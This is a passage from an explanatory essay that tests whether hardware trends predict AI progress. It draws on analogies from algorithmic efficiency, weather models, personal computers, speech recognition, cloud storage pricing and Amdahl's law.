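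The measured *rate* of software progress has a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that differ only in size. Their efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Some of what looked like a series of inventions may be the benefit of one invention, the transformer, growing as developers bought more chips.

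If software gains depend on the scale of computing, software progress would slow when hardware growth slows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as computing grew. With computing held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, with almost all of that gain coming from the switch to the transformer. Forethought also cites studies in which mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, reduces the computing needed for large runs by a factor of 7 or 20, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of two.

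Developers also need compute to discover better software. A method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small trial. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Better data may be a partial exception. Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks data explains this better than gains that depend on scale.

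Some work counts as both hardware and software progress, so it is easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' computing capacity. When it buys more chips, delays from connecting them reduce that share to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the code and bring the share back to 60%. They can fairly claim a 1.5-fold software gain, but a forecaster who already assumed 60% use of the new chips would count that gain twice by multiplying by 1.5.

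### The hardware lottery

Hardware also influences which software people invent. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and programming tools, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to it because they did one calculation after another. Progress sped up once researchers began using graphics chips, which had been designed for video games. Hooker cites a Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

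The transformer benefited in the same way. It can process all the words of a training passage at once, so it can use thousands of cores in parallel, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues measure training in operations rather than hours, so their figures leave out this part of the transformer's advantage.

Faster chips don't help every method equally. Nvidia's tensor cores speed up programs that multiply large grids of numbers and do little for other programs. Hooker worried that specialised chips would make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. If the next important method needs a different kind of arithmetic, progress in AI chips may not help it much, and researchers may not discover that it works.

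### Weather forecasts without the equations

Weather forecasting had one of the steadiest relationships between computing and results, based on NOAA's record. Those forecasts came from physics-based models, which calculate how air, heat and moisture move through the atmosphere in steps of a few minutes.

In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the process, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. That takes under a minute on a single AI chip, while a conventional forecast can take a supercomputer an hour or more. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. ECMWF put its own learned model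 into regular service in February 2025 and estimated that each forecast uses about 1,000 times less energy than one from its physics-based model.

With the physics-based method, better forecasts required many times more computing. NOAA's trend line reflected that, so extending the line could predict computing needs only as long as forecasters kept using that method. The new method also needed hardware, since GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 AI chips, but its developers had to train it only once.

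GraphCast still depends on the older models. Its 39 years of training data came from ECMWF, which had used a physics-based model to combine old observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. The starting conditions for each new forecast come from a similar process. The network needs little computing to make a forecast, but the data it learned from took decades of observations and a great deal of conventional computing to produce.

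## What does the history of personal computers show?

People who expect AI to keep pace with hardware often cite the personal computer (PC). In the early 1980s, PCs were slow and expensive and could barely draw a picture, but twenty years later they could play films. Sceptics complain that PCs are still slow enough to make people wait.

### Cheaper machines and new uses

The simplest version of the 1981 IBM PC cost $1,565 without a screen or a disk drive. According to HumanProgress, it had 16 kilobytes of memory, enough for about six pages of text. Many people in the industry doubted that ordinary households would ever want one. Ken Olsen, head of the computer maker DEC, said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home, though he later explained that he had meant a computer that ran the house.

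Computing then got cheaper for decades. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared 253 devices by how fast they did standard tasks. Measured against a person who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers with a pencil, computers had improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the tasks. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing*, puts growth in computing power at close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002. The gains seem to have been even faster while PCs were spreading, since AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* uses Nordhaus's figures to estimate a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s.

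Price indices are harder to construct for computers than for bread. A shopper in 1995 could rarely buy a new 1985 computer for less money, but could buy a much better one for a similar price, so economists have to estimate what the improvement was worth. Nordhaus reports that early studies found prices falling 15% to 30% a year after this adjustment, and more recent ones 25% to 45%. The National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) mentions unpublished estimates of 40% to 45% a year for PCs. After ten years, the equivalent of a $3,000 machine would cost about $170 if prices fell 25% a year, and about $8 if they fell 45%.

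Cheaper hardware made new uses practical. Xerox researchers had a working graphical interface, with windows and a mouse, in 1973. Xerox began selling workstations with such an interface in 1981, at more than $16,000 each. Apple's Macintosh brought the price down to $2,495 in 1984. Its black-and-white screen had 512 × 342 dots, and storing one screenful took about 22 kilobytes, more memory than the cheapest IBM PC had in 1981.

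Music came next. A minute of CD-quality sound takes up about 10 megabytes. The MP3 format cuts that to about one, but the computer has to decompress the file as it plays. Ordinary PCs became fast enough to do this in the mid-1990s, and fast enough to do it for films a few years later.

These examples support the optimist, because engineers knew how to do each task before most people could afford a machine that did it. Once Xerox had shown that a graphical interface worked, price was the main obstacle, and someone who followed prices could have guessed fairly well when offices and homes would get one. But music also depended on clever compression, without which people would have had to wait for much larger disks.

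### Wirth's law

In *A Plea for Lean Software*, the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995) complained that programmers were wasting the gains in hardware. He wrote that a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes around 1970, but that editors in 1995 needed a hundred times as much memory to do much the same job. Intel's main line of processors had become 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, for about three times the price, yet programs did not feel faster. Wirth quoted a colleague, Martin Reiser, whose remark is now known as Wirth's law: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." A joke from 1990s computing conferences, "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away," made the same point about Andy Grove, who ran Intel, and Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft.

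Wirth blamed software companies for adding almost any feature customers asked for, and deadlines for leaving programmers no time to simplify. He also thought fast hardware had made everyone tolerant of careless work. To show that software could be simpler, he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote a complete system called Oberon in three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler (which turns a programmer's code into a program the machine can run), took up less than 200 kilobytes. But the basic system showed only text.

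Wirth's law, which taken literally means that every task takes longer each year, was sometimes accurate for office programs. In 2008 Randall Kennedy of InfoWorld compared Microsoft Office 2007 on a typical 2007 PC with Office 2000 on a typical PC from 2000, and found that the newer program and machine did the same task at half the speed. At about the same time, a Datamation columnist calculated that Moore's law should have made his PC 32 times as fast as the one he had used in 1998, but wrote that it felt only a little faster. Wirth himself said that laws of this kind can be neither proved nor refuted, and some software clearly breaks his, such as the optimisation solvers that got faster on fixed hardware for two decades.

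### From keypress to screen

Dan Luu, a programmer, had the same feeling about his computers but did not trust it, so he filmed them with high-speed cameras. He measured the time from the moment a key began to move until the character had fully appeared on the screen. The Mac Observer reprints his results, which include these:

| Computer | Year | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
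| TI-99/4A | 1981 | 40 |
| Custom gaming PC with a very fast screen | 2014 | 50 |
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 60 |
| ThinkPad 13 with ChromeOS | 2017 | 70 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows 10 | 2017 | 200 |

The gaming PC was slower than the Apple to display a letter, even though its processor runs at 3,500 times the clock rate and has over 500,000 times as many transistors.

Most of the delay on a modern machine comes from waiting. The Apple IIe checks its keys 556 times a second, while many modern keyboards do so only 100 to 200 times. The keypress then passes through several programs, each of which may have to wait to run, and the picture waits for the next time the screen refreshes. Andy Matuschak, who used to work on the iPhone's software at Apple, told Luu that the calculation itself takes only a few milliseconds. If it takes 5 milliseconds out of 100, a processor a thousand times faster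 reduces the total to about 95. Luu cut the delay on the gaming PC by 90 milliseconds with the same processor, by raising the screen's refresh rate from 24 to 165 times a second.

Luu tested whatever machines he came across, on a task that hardly depends on processor speed. If he had timed video editing, the Apple IIe would have come last. Still, the delays he measured are probably long enough to matter. Ink & Switch, a research group that studies software tools, knows of no study of the shortest typing delay people can notice, but it reports that people notice a delay of about 70 milliseconds after tapping a touchscreen.

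### What people got instead of speed

Luu also gives the best reply to the complaint. The Apple IIe was quick partly because it ran one simple program at a time. A modern operating system lets many programs share the machine, and programmers don't need to know what else will be running. A keyboard with its own processor responds more slowly than the Apple's simple circuit, but its owner can change what the keys do. The iPad Pro, the fastest tablet in his tests, got its speed from more complicated engineering, which is the opposite of what Wirth recommended.

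The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2001 that most people may use only a fifth of a program's features, but they each use a different fifth, so a lean version would lack something that almost everyone needs. Wirth had already rejected convenience as a justification for larger programs, saying that an editor still only inserts, deletes and moves text. That seems too strict, since his 8,000-byte editor could not have shown a photograph or a page of Chinese.

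But sales of the new software don't prove that people liked the exchange. Most PCs came with Windows already installed, and Wirth argued that customers had trouble telling essential features from decorative ones. Some of the growth also has nothing to do with features. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) describes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs, and simple products that import 1,600 pieces of other people's code, which harms security.

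Developers used much of the extra computing power to add features and to make their own work easier, and a speed test measures neither. Luu noticed that the makers of some terminal programs, which let people type commands to the computer, shortened the programs' delays after someone published measurements of them. AI developers already measure accuracy on tests constantly, so they are unlikely to waste hardware gains there as the developers of office software did. They could more easily neglect qualities that few people measure.

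### The case of dictation

Dictation software tests the analogy better than typing delays do, because it needs a lot of computing and people spent decades trying to make it work. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Reddy and two colleagues recount his 1976 prediction that a system for connected speech could be built for $20,000 within ten years. His group at Carnegie Mellon University had already built Hearsay-I, which recognised spoken chess moves. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* also describes DRAGON, a 1974 system by James and Janet Baker that treated speech as a statistical problem.

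The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems and effectively bet the company on hardware progress. They aimed to produce the best speech recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, and to improve it as the computers improved. Their 1990 product cost $9,000 and required a pause after every word. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, released in 1997 after 15 years of development, accepted continuous speech and cost $695. Reddy's forecast came true later than he expected, but at a price far below his $20,000. This progress helps explain why Moravec counted speech among the successes of the 1990s, and why Bill Gates predicted in 1997 that speech would be a standard way to use a computer within ten years.

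Progress in speech recognition then seemed to stop. Researchers measure it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In his 2010 essay *Rest in Peas*, Robert Fortner argued that speech recognition had quietly died. According to Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, accuracy topped out at 80% in 2001, Carnegie Mellon researchers found no change in 2006, and neither more data nor more computing power helped. A doubling every two years would have given chips more than twenty times as many transistors between 2001 and 2010.

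Fortner's critics made some good points. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the essay poorly informed and compared it to declaring aeronautics dead because airliners can't reach the moon. Gizmodo said he had neglected phones, where recognition was already useful for limited jobs such as call-centre menus. The 80% figure is also for free conversation, which is much harder to recognise than dictation into a headset by someone whose voice the program has learned. Even so, most people were still typing after Gates's ten years had passed.

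The improvement came from neural networks with many layers. The older programs used hidden Markov models to follow the order of sounds, and a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to score how well each moment of audio fitted each sound. The new programs replaced the Gaussian mixture with a neural network. In 2011 a team at Microsoft trained both kinds on the same 309 hours of phone calls, using graphics chips for the network. The word error rate fell from 27.4% with the older method to 18.5% with the new one. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of calls to do as well, so more data had helped it, contrary to what Fortner believed.

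Five years later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% on calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), a competing group tested human transcribers itself and concluded that no recogniser had yet matched people on those calls, and that doing so on calls between friends and family was "a distant dream". The training data came almost entirely from calls between strangers, and recognisers performed badly on speech unlike their training data.

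Problems of this kind have persisted. Awni (2017), in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, wrote that speech recognisers worked for some people most of the time, and needed to work for all people all of the time. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked people from varied language backgrounds in the United States to say street names, and tested 15 models from companies including OpenAI and Google. The models had low error rates on standard tests but got 44% of the street-name transcriptions wrong on average, and the street names would matter more to an ambulance dispatcher.

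Optimists can reasonably cite this history as evidence. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) recall in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that researchers had some success using neural networks for speech two decades earlier. The hardware of the time could not train networks with many layers on large amounts of data. On this reading, progress depended on better hardware, and the stall of the 2000s was a pause before that hardware produced results.

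But Hinton and colleagues say that the learning algorithms had been inadequate too, which sceptics can cite in their favour. Anyone who had extended the gains of the 1990s along the hardware trend in 2001 would have been wrong for about a decade, and nothing in the trend showed when the stall would end. Reddy and his co-authors also give much of the credit to data, which companies could collect in huge amounts once phones sent people's speech to data centres. Dictation therefore fits the view that hardware is necessary better than the view that it is sufficient, and it counts against using hardware to predict the pace of progress.

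### Computers and productivity

Economists had a version of this dispute about the whole economy. In a 1987 book review, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work, had grown by nearly 3% a year in the decades after the Second World War. Since the early 1970s it had grown by only about 1.5% a year, while companies were filling their offices with computers.

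Productivity growth then rose to nearly 3% again from about 1995 to 2004. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David had used the history of electricity to suggest why the gains might be late. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of work. That took about forty years from the first power stations. Computers might likewise do little for productivity until companies changed how they worked.

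Evidence from individual companies supports him. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994, and found that computers contributed up to five times as much to productivity growth over five to seven years as over a single year. The delay suggests that buying faster machines wasn't enough, and that firms also needed time to retrain staff and redesign their work.

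Reorganisation is only part of the explanation. Computers were still a small part of all business equipment in 1987, so they could not have moved the national figures much. Some of the later rise came from the factories that made computers and chips rather than the businesses that used them. Measurement also matters, because statisticians who underestimate how fast the price of computing falls also underestimate how much real output grows (Bennett School, 2023).

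The next slowdown in productivity growth, which began in many countries in the mid-2000s, is harder to explain by hardware alone. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) took new kinds of chips and cloud computing into account and found that the cost of computation kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s. Productivity growth therefore slowed about a decade before hardware progress did. Some economists say that the benefits of newer technology are still to come. They may be right, but people can say this about any technology that has disappointed so far, so no one can test the claim unless it specifies when the benefits will arrive.

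### The technologies people forget

People choose the PC as an analogy because they know it succeeded. To learn how often improving hardware leads to a successful product, one would also have to count the failures, which hardly anyone remembers.

Engineers at Bell Labs developed bubble memory in the late 1960s to store data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film. It had no moving parts and kept its contents when the power went off, and in the 1970s several large companies expected it to replace disks. Its capacity grew quickly, from about 92,000 bits in a chip Texas Instruments sold in 1977 to a million bits in an Intel chip two years later. But disks and ordinary memory chips were also getting cheaper, and most manufacturers gave up on bubble memory in the early 1980s. Extrapolating from its elevenfold gain in capacity would have wrongly predicted a great success.

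Computer storage as a whole still improved, which fits Kurzweil's expectation that one technology would take over from another. That is a fair defense of forecasts about computing in general, but it helps less with forecasting a particular product, because good enough hardware doesn't guarantee buyers either. Television makers, for example, had the hardware for 3D sets in the 2010s but stopped making them within a few years.

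The PC analogy works best for tasks that computers can already do at a high price, as Xerox's machines could in 1973. Suppose an AI system can do a legal research task reliably, but uses $1,000 of computing each time. If a dollar buys 49% more computing every year, the cost will fall to $10 in under twelve years, and sooner if the software improves. But if no system can do the task reliably at any price, falling prices don't show when one will be able to. In 1997, for example, no computer a company could buy, even one a hundred times faster than a PC, could transcribe a conversation as well as a typist.

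## What does the history of cloud storage show?

Cloud storage means keeping files on a company's disks and reaching them over the internet. People use it as an analogy for AI because it started out cheap and incomplete, but large companies came to depend on it. The best-known service is Amazon's S3 (Simple Storage Service), which opened in March 2006 to programmers who needed to store pictures, videos and other files.

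Cloud storage hardware consists of disks, the servers that hold them and the network. Software assigns each file to disks, makes several copies, replaces copies lost when a disk breaks, gives readers the latest version (consistency) and checks who may open the file (access control).

### Early gaps that closed

Amazon's storage service, S3, launched with room for about one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, according to *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). An analyst quoted in Enterprise Storage Forum's *Amazon Launches Web Storage Service* called the price "interesting but not earth-shattering" and thought the service would fail if moving data cost as much as Amazon seemed to be charging. By August 2006, customers had stored 800 million files, according to eWeek's *Amazons Banks Rise with Online Storage Content*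 (2006). S3 now holds more than 500 trillion files on tens of millions of disks.

The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto compared AI with the cloud in *Growth of AI Through a Cloud Lens* (about 2023). He started with EC2, Amazon's server rental service, which launched in 2006 without persistent storage. For the first two years, customers who shut down a server lost whatever was on its disk. AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026) confirms that Amazon added persistent disks in 2008 and private networks in 2009. Sceptics said that real businesses would never use the cloud, then that the largest companies wouldn't, then regulated companies, then governments. Today parts of US national defence run on it. Hashimoto heard similar dismissals of AI, including the claim, already proved wrong, that it would never write large amounts of code.

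Hashimoto makes a good case against dismissing a technology because its first version lacks something. But Amazon's engineers knew how to fill these gaps, because companies had used persistent disks and private networks in their own buildings for years. They also didn't have to wait for better disks. Some gaps in AI were similar. Hashimoto wrote that connecting language models to up-to-date information was in its infancy, and developers have since made it routine by letting models use search engines. Reliability is different, because engineers have no older machine to copy that answers legal or medical questions reliably. Hashimoto thought people would learn to trust AI at scale, but he wrote that reliable answers to some questions might be impossible. He also left human-level AI out of the comparison because nobody had demonstrated it.

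Bitmasons' *Why AI reminds me of cloud computing* uses the same history to argue for caution. He agrees that cloud computing mattered, but says early enthusiasts wrongly expected it to work like a utility and reliably save money. He expects people to look back on today's AI forecasts in the same way. Both writers may be right, since AI could matter, as the first writer predicts, even if nobody knows how.

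### Kryder's law

Cloud storage depends on cheap disks, and for decades disks improved at least as fast as chips did under Moore's law. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, published in 2005, named the exponential growth in the number of bits per square inch of disk after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. By then the number had grown from 2,000 in 1956 to 100 billion, including a thousandfold gain in the previous fifteen years. That gain works out to one doubling every eighteen months, the same rate the magazine gave for processor speed, though it called the processor rate "a snail's pace" by comparison.

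David Rosenthal, an engineer who studies long-term storage, had treated storage density and price as the same thing. In DSHR's Blog's *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012), he acknowledged that they differ, but found that they had moved roughly together. The price of a gigabyte of disk fell 30% to 40% a year for thirty years, according to DSHR's Blog (2017). People came to believe that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years "could afford to store it forever", in Rosenthal's words (The Register, 2014).

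The belief follows from a simple sum. Suppose storing an archive costs $100 in the first year and the price falls by a fraction *r* every year. The total cost of keeping it forever is

100 + 100(1 − *r*) + 100(1 − *r*)² + … = 100/*r*

If prices fall 35% a year, the total is $286, which is less than the cost of three years of storage at the starting price. If they fall 13% a year, the total is $769. If they stop falling, the total has no limit, although interest on money set aside would help to pay for it.

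Disk progress slowed in 2010. Rosenthal and a colleague, Preeti Gupta, showed that the slowdown started before the floods in Thailand that destroyed 40% of the world's disk-making capacity in October 2011. By 2014 a gigabyte cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. Rosenthal and Gupta compared two slower rates of price decline for the following years, 10% and 20%, and the prices that one large buyer paid up to 2017 were between the two projections.

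The slower pace has lasted. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026), a talk by two IBM engineers, puts the growth in disk density from 2012 to 2025 at 8.5% a year and the fall in price per bit at 13% a year. Prices fell faster than density grew partly because manufacturers put more platters into each drive. Density has grown about 19-fold since 2005, while the previous thousandfold gain took less time. The industry had expected faster growth. An earlier edition of the talk (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) compared actual growth of 8% a year with an industry roadmap of 15%.

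Kryder calculated in 2009 that if density kept growing 40% a year, a 40-terabyte drive would cost about $40 in 2020, or $1 a terabyte. The average in 2025 was still $15 a terabyte. Scientific American described his team's work on the technology that was supposed to come next, which heats the disk briefly with each write so that smaller spots can hold their magnetism. Seagate has shipped such drives in quantity only since early 2025, according to DSHR's Blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026).

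Kryder was wrong about products too. He expected tiny disks to replace flash memory, which stores data on chips, but flash replaced the tiny disks. He also expected the average American to own 10 to 20 disk drives within a few years.

### The price of a gigabyte

Customers of a cloud service pay its list price rather than the price of a disk. The table gives Amazon's standard S3 price for the first terabyte in its main US region.

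| Date | Cents per gigabyte per month |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | 15.0 |
| February 2012 | 12.5 |
| December 2012 | 9.5 |
| February 2014 | 8.5 |
| April 2014 | 3.0 |
| December 2016 | 2.3 |
| March 2026 | slightly over 2 |

Amazon's cloud storage price has fallen about 85% in twenty years, but the big reductions came after disk progress had slowed. Just before the cut that AWS (2012) announced, the first terabyte still cost 14 cents a gigabyte, only 7% less than at launch, even though disk prices had been falling by 30% to 40% a year for most of that time. The largest customers paid less, at 5.5 cents a gigabyte for storage beyond 5,000 terabytes.

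AWS (2014) cut the price by 65% from 1 April 2014, although disks had not become 65% cheaper that spring. This one cut made up more than half of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. ITPro's *AWS makes further price cuts in cloud storage war* reported that Amazon announced it one day after Google announced similar cuts, so Amazon probably chose the date because of competition.

The standard price has hardly changed in the nearly ten years since AWS (2016) introduced a price 85% below the original. If it had fallen 13% a year, as disk prices did, it would now be about 0.65 cents. Many customers pay less than the standard price, however. The cuts in AWS's *Amazon S3 announces a price reduction up to 31%* (2021) apply to three other kinds of S3 storage, and Amazon estimates that customers have saved $6 billion with a service that moves rarely used files to cheaper storage.

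Disks are only a small part of what an S3 customer pays for. At 2.3 cents a gigabyte, renting a terabyte costs $23 a month, more than the $15 it costs to buy a terabyte of disk. Over five years the rent comes to $1,380, while the disks for three full copies would cost $45, or about 3% of that. The rest covers servers, electricity, buildings, engineers, spare capacity and profit. A forecaster could have predicted disk prices perfectly and still been badly wrong about the price of S3.

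Fees add to the bill, as the analyst had feared in 2006. DSHR's Blog reports a survey by Wasabi in which about half of the organisations had exceeded their cloud storage budgets, and actual spending was about double the advertised price of the storage. Wasabi competes with Amazon, so the figures may be exaggerated.

Some companies relied on the old trend and offered unlimited storage for a fixed fee. Microsoft promised it to Office 365 subscribers in 2014 and withdrew the offer a year later, complaining that a few people had each stored more than 75 terabytes. Large buyers paid 2.5 to 5 cents a gigabyte for disks in those years, so one copy of that much data needed about $2,000 to $4,000 of disk. Amazon ended its unlimited plan for consumers in 2017, and Dropbox ended one for businesses in 2023. Each gigabyte had become cheaper to store, but this had also made it easier for people to collect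 more data.

Storage hardware has at times become more expensive. The average price of flash rose from $50 a terabyte in 2023, the figure in Lauhoff and Decad (2024), to $75 in 2024, and was still $66 to $70 in 2025. DSHR's Blog (2025) cited a report that disk makers were raising prices and taking longer to deliver because of demand from AI companies, and by June 2026 Rosenthal described disk prices as "skyrocketing". Rising demand has also made some AI chips more expensive to rent, even though the chips had not got worse. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving AI chips in advance by about 15%, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, after cutting the price of other AI chip rentals by up to 45% the year before.

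### Four broken disks a day

The guarantee claim does better here than the pace claim, because cheap disks did lead to better software. They did so partly by breaking. Backblaze (2026), a storage company that publishes its disks' failure rates, reports that 1.39% of them fail per year over the long run. A company with 100,000 such disks loses

100,000 × 0.0139 / 365 ≈ 3.8 disks a day

and one with ten million loses about 380. Backblaze itself lost 4,317 in 2025, or about twelve a day, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*. At this scale, engineers cannot treat a failure as an emergency.

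Google had run into this problem before Amazon opened S3. In *The Google File System* (2003), Sanjay Ghemawat, Howard Gobioff and Shun-Tak Leung described how the company stored huge files on thousands of cheap disks:

1. The software cuts each file into pieces of 64 megabytes and puts three copies of each piece on different machines.
2. One machine, the master, keeps a list of where every copy is, and the others report to it regularly.
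3. Each machine keeps checksums, short numbers calculated from the data, and recalculates them to detect damage.
4. When a copy is lost or damaged, the master has another machine make a new one from a good copy. Pieces with the fewest copies left go first.

To test recovery, Google's engineers shut down a machine that held 600 gigabytes of data. The system restored all the missing copies in 23 minutes. When they shut down two machines at once, 266 pieces of data were left with a single copy, and the system made a second copy of each within two minutes.

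Cheap disks made it affordable to keep three copies of each file, but most of the safety comes from the software that replaces lost copies. Suppose the three copies are on separate disks, each disk has a 1.4% chance of failing in a year, and failures are independent. If nobody replaces lost copies, the chance that all three disks have failed after ten years is about 1 in 440. If software replaces each lost copy within a day, the chance of losing the file in ten years falls below one in a billion. Halving the disks' failure rate would reduce either figure only seven- or eightfold.

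The weak assumption is that copies fail independently. A fire can destroy neighbouring copies, and disks of the same model can share a fault. Backblaze recently found two mechanical faults in one group of drives, one of which appeared when the drives lost and regained power. Its staff stopped putting new data on the suspect drives and switched them off and on less often while they investigated.

Storage software can also use a checksum to tell which copy is good. Because the software can recognise failures, cheap, unreliable parts can make a reliable system. AI developers often have no similar way to check which answer is right when a model answers the same question several times, which seems to be the most important difference between the two cases.

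Amazon also had to write new software. All Things Distributed's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon S3* (2021), by Amazon's chief technology officer, says that existing storage systems of the kind Amazon needed could not grow large enough. Amazon's launch announcement, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006), says that S3 used inexpensive parts and that "frequent node failure is the norm" (a node is one machine). Today separate programs inspect every byte in S3 and start repairs when they find damage.

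### Two versions of one shopping cart

When a system keeps several copies of its data, the copies can disagree. In 2007 Amazon's engineers published a paper on Dynamo, the system that stored customers' shopping carts. They wanted customers to always be able to add an item, even while disks and network links were failing.

Dynamo typically kept three copies of each shopping cart. It treated a change as saved once two copies had it, and it read two copies when someone opened the cart. Since 2 + 2 is more than 3, at least one of the copies read should include the latest change. During a failure, Dynamo accepted changes on whatever machines it could reach and recorded which version each change had started from. If two versions conflicted, it gave both to the shopping program, which combined them. This kept every added item, but a deleted item could come back. Over one day, 99.94% of requests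 returned exactly one version, so this was rare.

Buying more disks cannot solve this problem. If the link between two data centres breaks, each centre can either refuse changes, which annoys customers, or accept them and risk the two copies of the data disagreeing. In 2002 Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that no system can guarantee both correct answers and a response to every request during such a break. Engineers can only make breaks rarer and choose which risk to take.

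S3 had a milder version of the problem. Until 2020, a program that replaced a file and immediately read it back might get the old version, so programmers wrote extra code to work around this. The old version could come from a cache, a quick temporary copy of S3's index of files. Amazon's engineers added a component that tracks changes, so the cache can check whether its entry is current. From December 2020, every read returned the latest saved version, at no extra charge. Automated proofs now check that this still holds whenever engineers change the index code.

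Amazon did eventually solve the problem, and cheap storage had given it millions of customers and a strong reason to do so. But the solution came more than fourteen years after the launch, and disks were already cheap for much of that time, so no one could have predicted the date from disk prices.

### What cheap storage left unsolved

In June 2017 Chris Vickery, a researcher at the security company UpGuard, found that anyone could download files on about 198 million American voters from S3 without a password. The files belonged to Deep Root Analytics, which had worked for the Republican National Committee, and included names, addresses, birth dates and guesses about the voters' political views. Deep Root said that a change to the access settings on 1 June had exposed them.

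The files were exposed because someone had wrongly made them public, an option S3 had always given its customers. The disks and software had worked correctly. The exposed files took up 1.1 terabytes, which cost about $25 a month to store at the list price. Cheap storage probably made such accidents worse, because a small company could afford to keep records on most of the country's adults. Amazon later added a setting that blocks public access to everything in an account, and since 2023 it has turned on similar protection by default for new storage areas. This prevents many mistakes, but customers can still turn it off.

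Conflicting copies also persist when the right way to resolve them depends on what the data mean. If two lawyers edit the same contract while offline, Dropbox saves both versions and labels one a "conflicted copy". The software cannot determine which clause the client agreed to.

People also have trouble finding what they have stored. Amazon now sells S3 Metadata, a searchable catalogue of a customer's files, because searching a very large collection item by item takes too long. But a catalogue helps only with what somebody has recorded about each file, so a scan named "final2.pdf" with no description is hard to find on any disk.

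Stored data can take years to become useful to others, as medical records show. By 2015 nearly all American hospitals kept records electronically, but in government surveys only about a quarter could find, receive and use patients' records from elsewhere and send their own. Different systems recorded the same facts in different ways, and some hospitals and software companies had little reason to make it easy for patients to leave. By 2023 about 70% of hospitals did all four at least some of the time. Shared data formats and a law against blocking the exchange of records probably contributed more to this increase than cheaper disks.

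## Why can a problem stay unsolved when hardware improves?

Disks had been cheap for many years before most American hospitals could exchange patients' records. A problem like this can stay unsolved because more computing power speeds up only part of the work, or because the amount of work grows faster than computing power. The data may also not exist, or people may not have decided what the system should do. These obstacles have different remedies, so a sceptic who is right about one may still be wrong about the others.

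### When only part of the work gets faster

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against relying on machines with many processors. Part of a program usually has to run one step after another, and extra processors do nothing for that part. The formula that engineers now call Amdahl's law applies to any job. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

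1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a lawyer spends five hours reading a contract and five hours discussing it with the client. If software makes the reading 1,000 times as fast, the whole job still takes just over five hours, and even faster reading can't bring it below five. Even if reading took up 99% of the time, speeding it up could never make the whole job more than 100 times as fast.

Something similar seems to be happening in programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Later tools write and edit code alongside the developer, and the newest complete tasks on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

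| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) | 2.8 |
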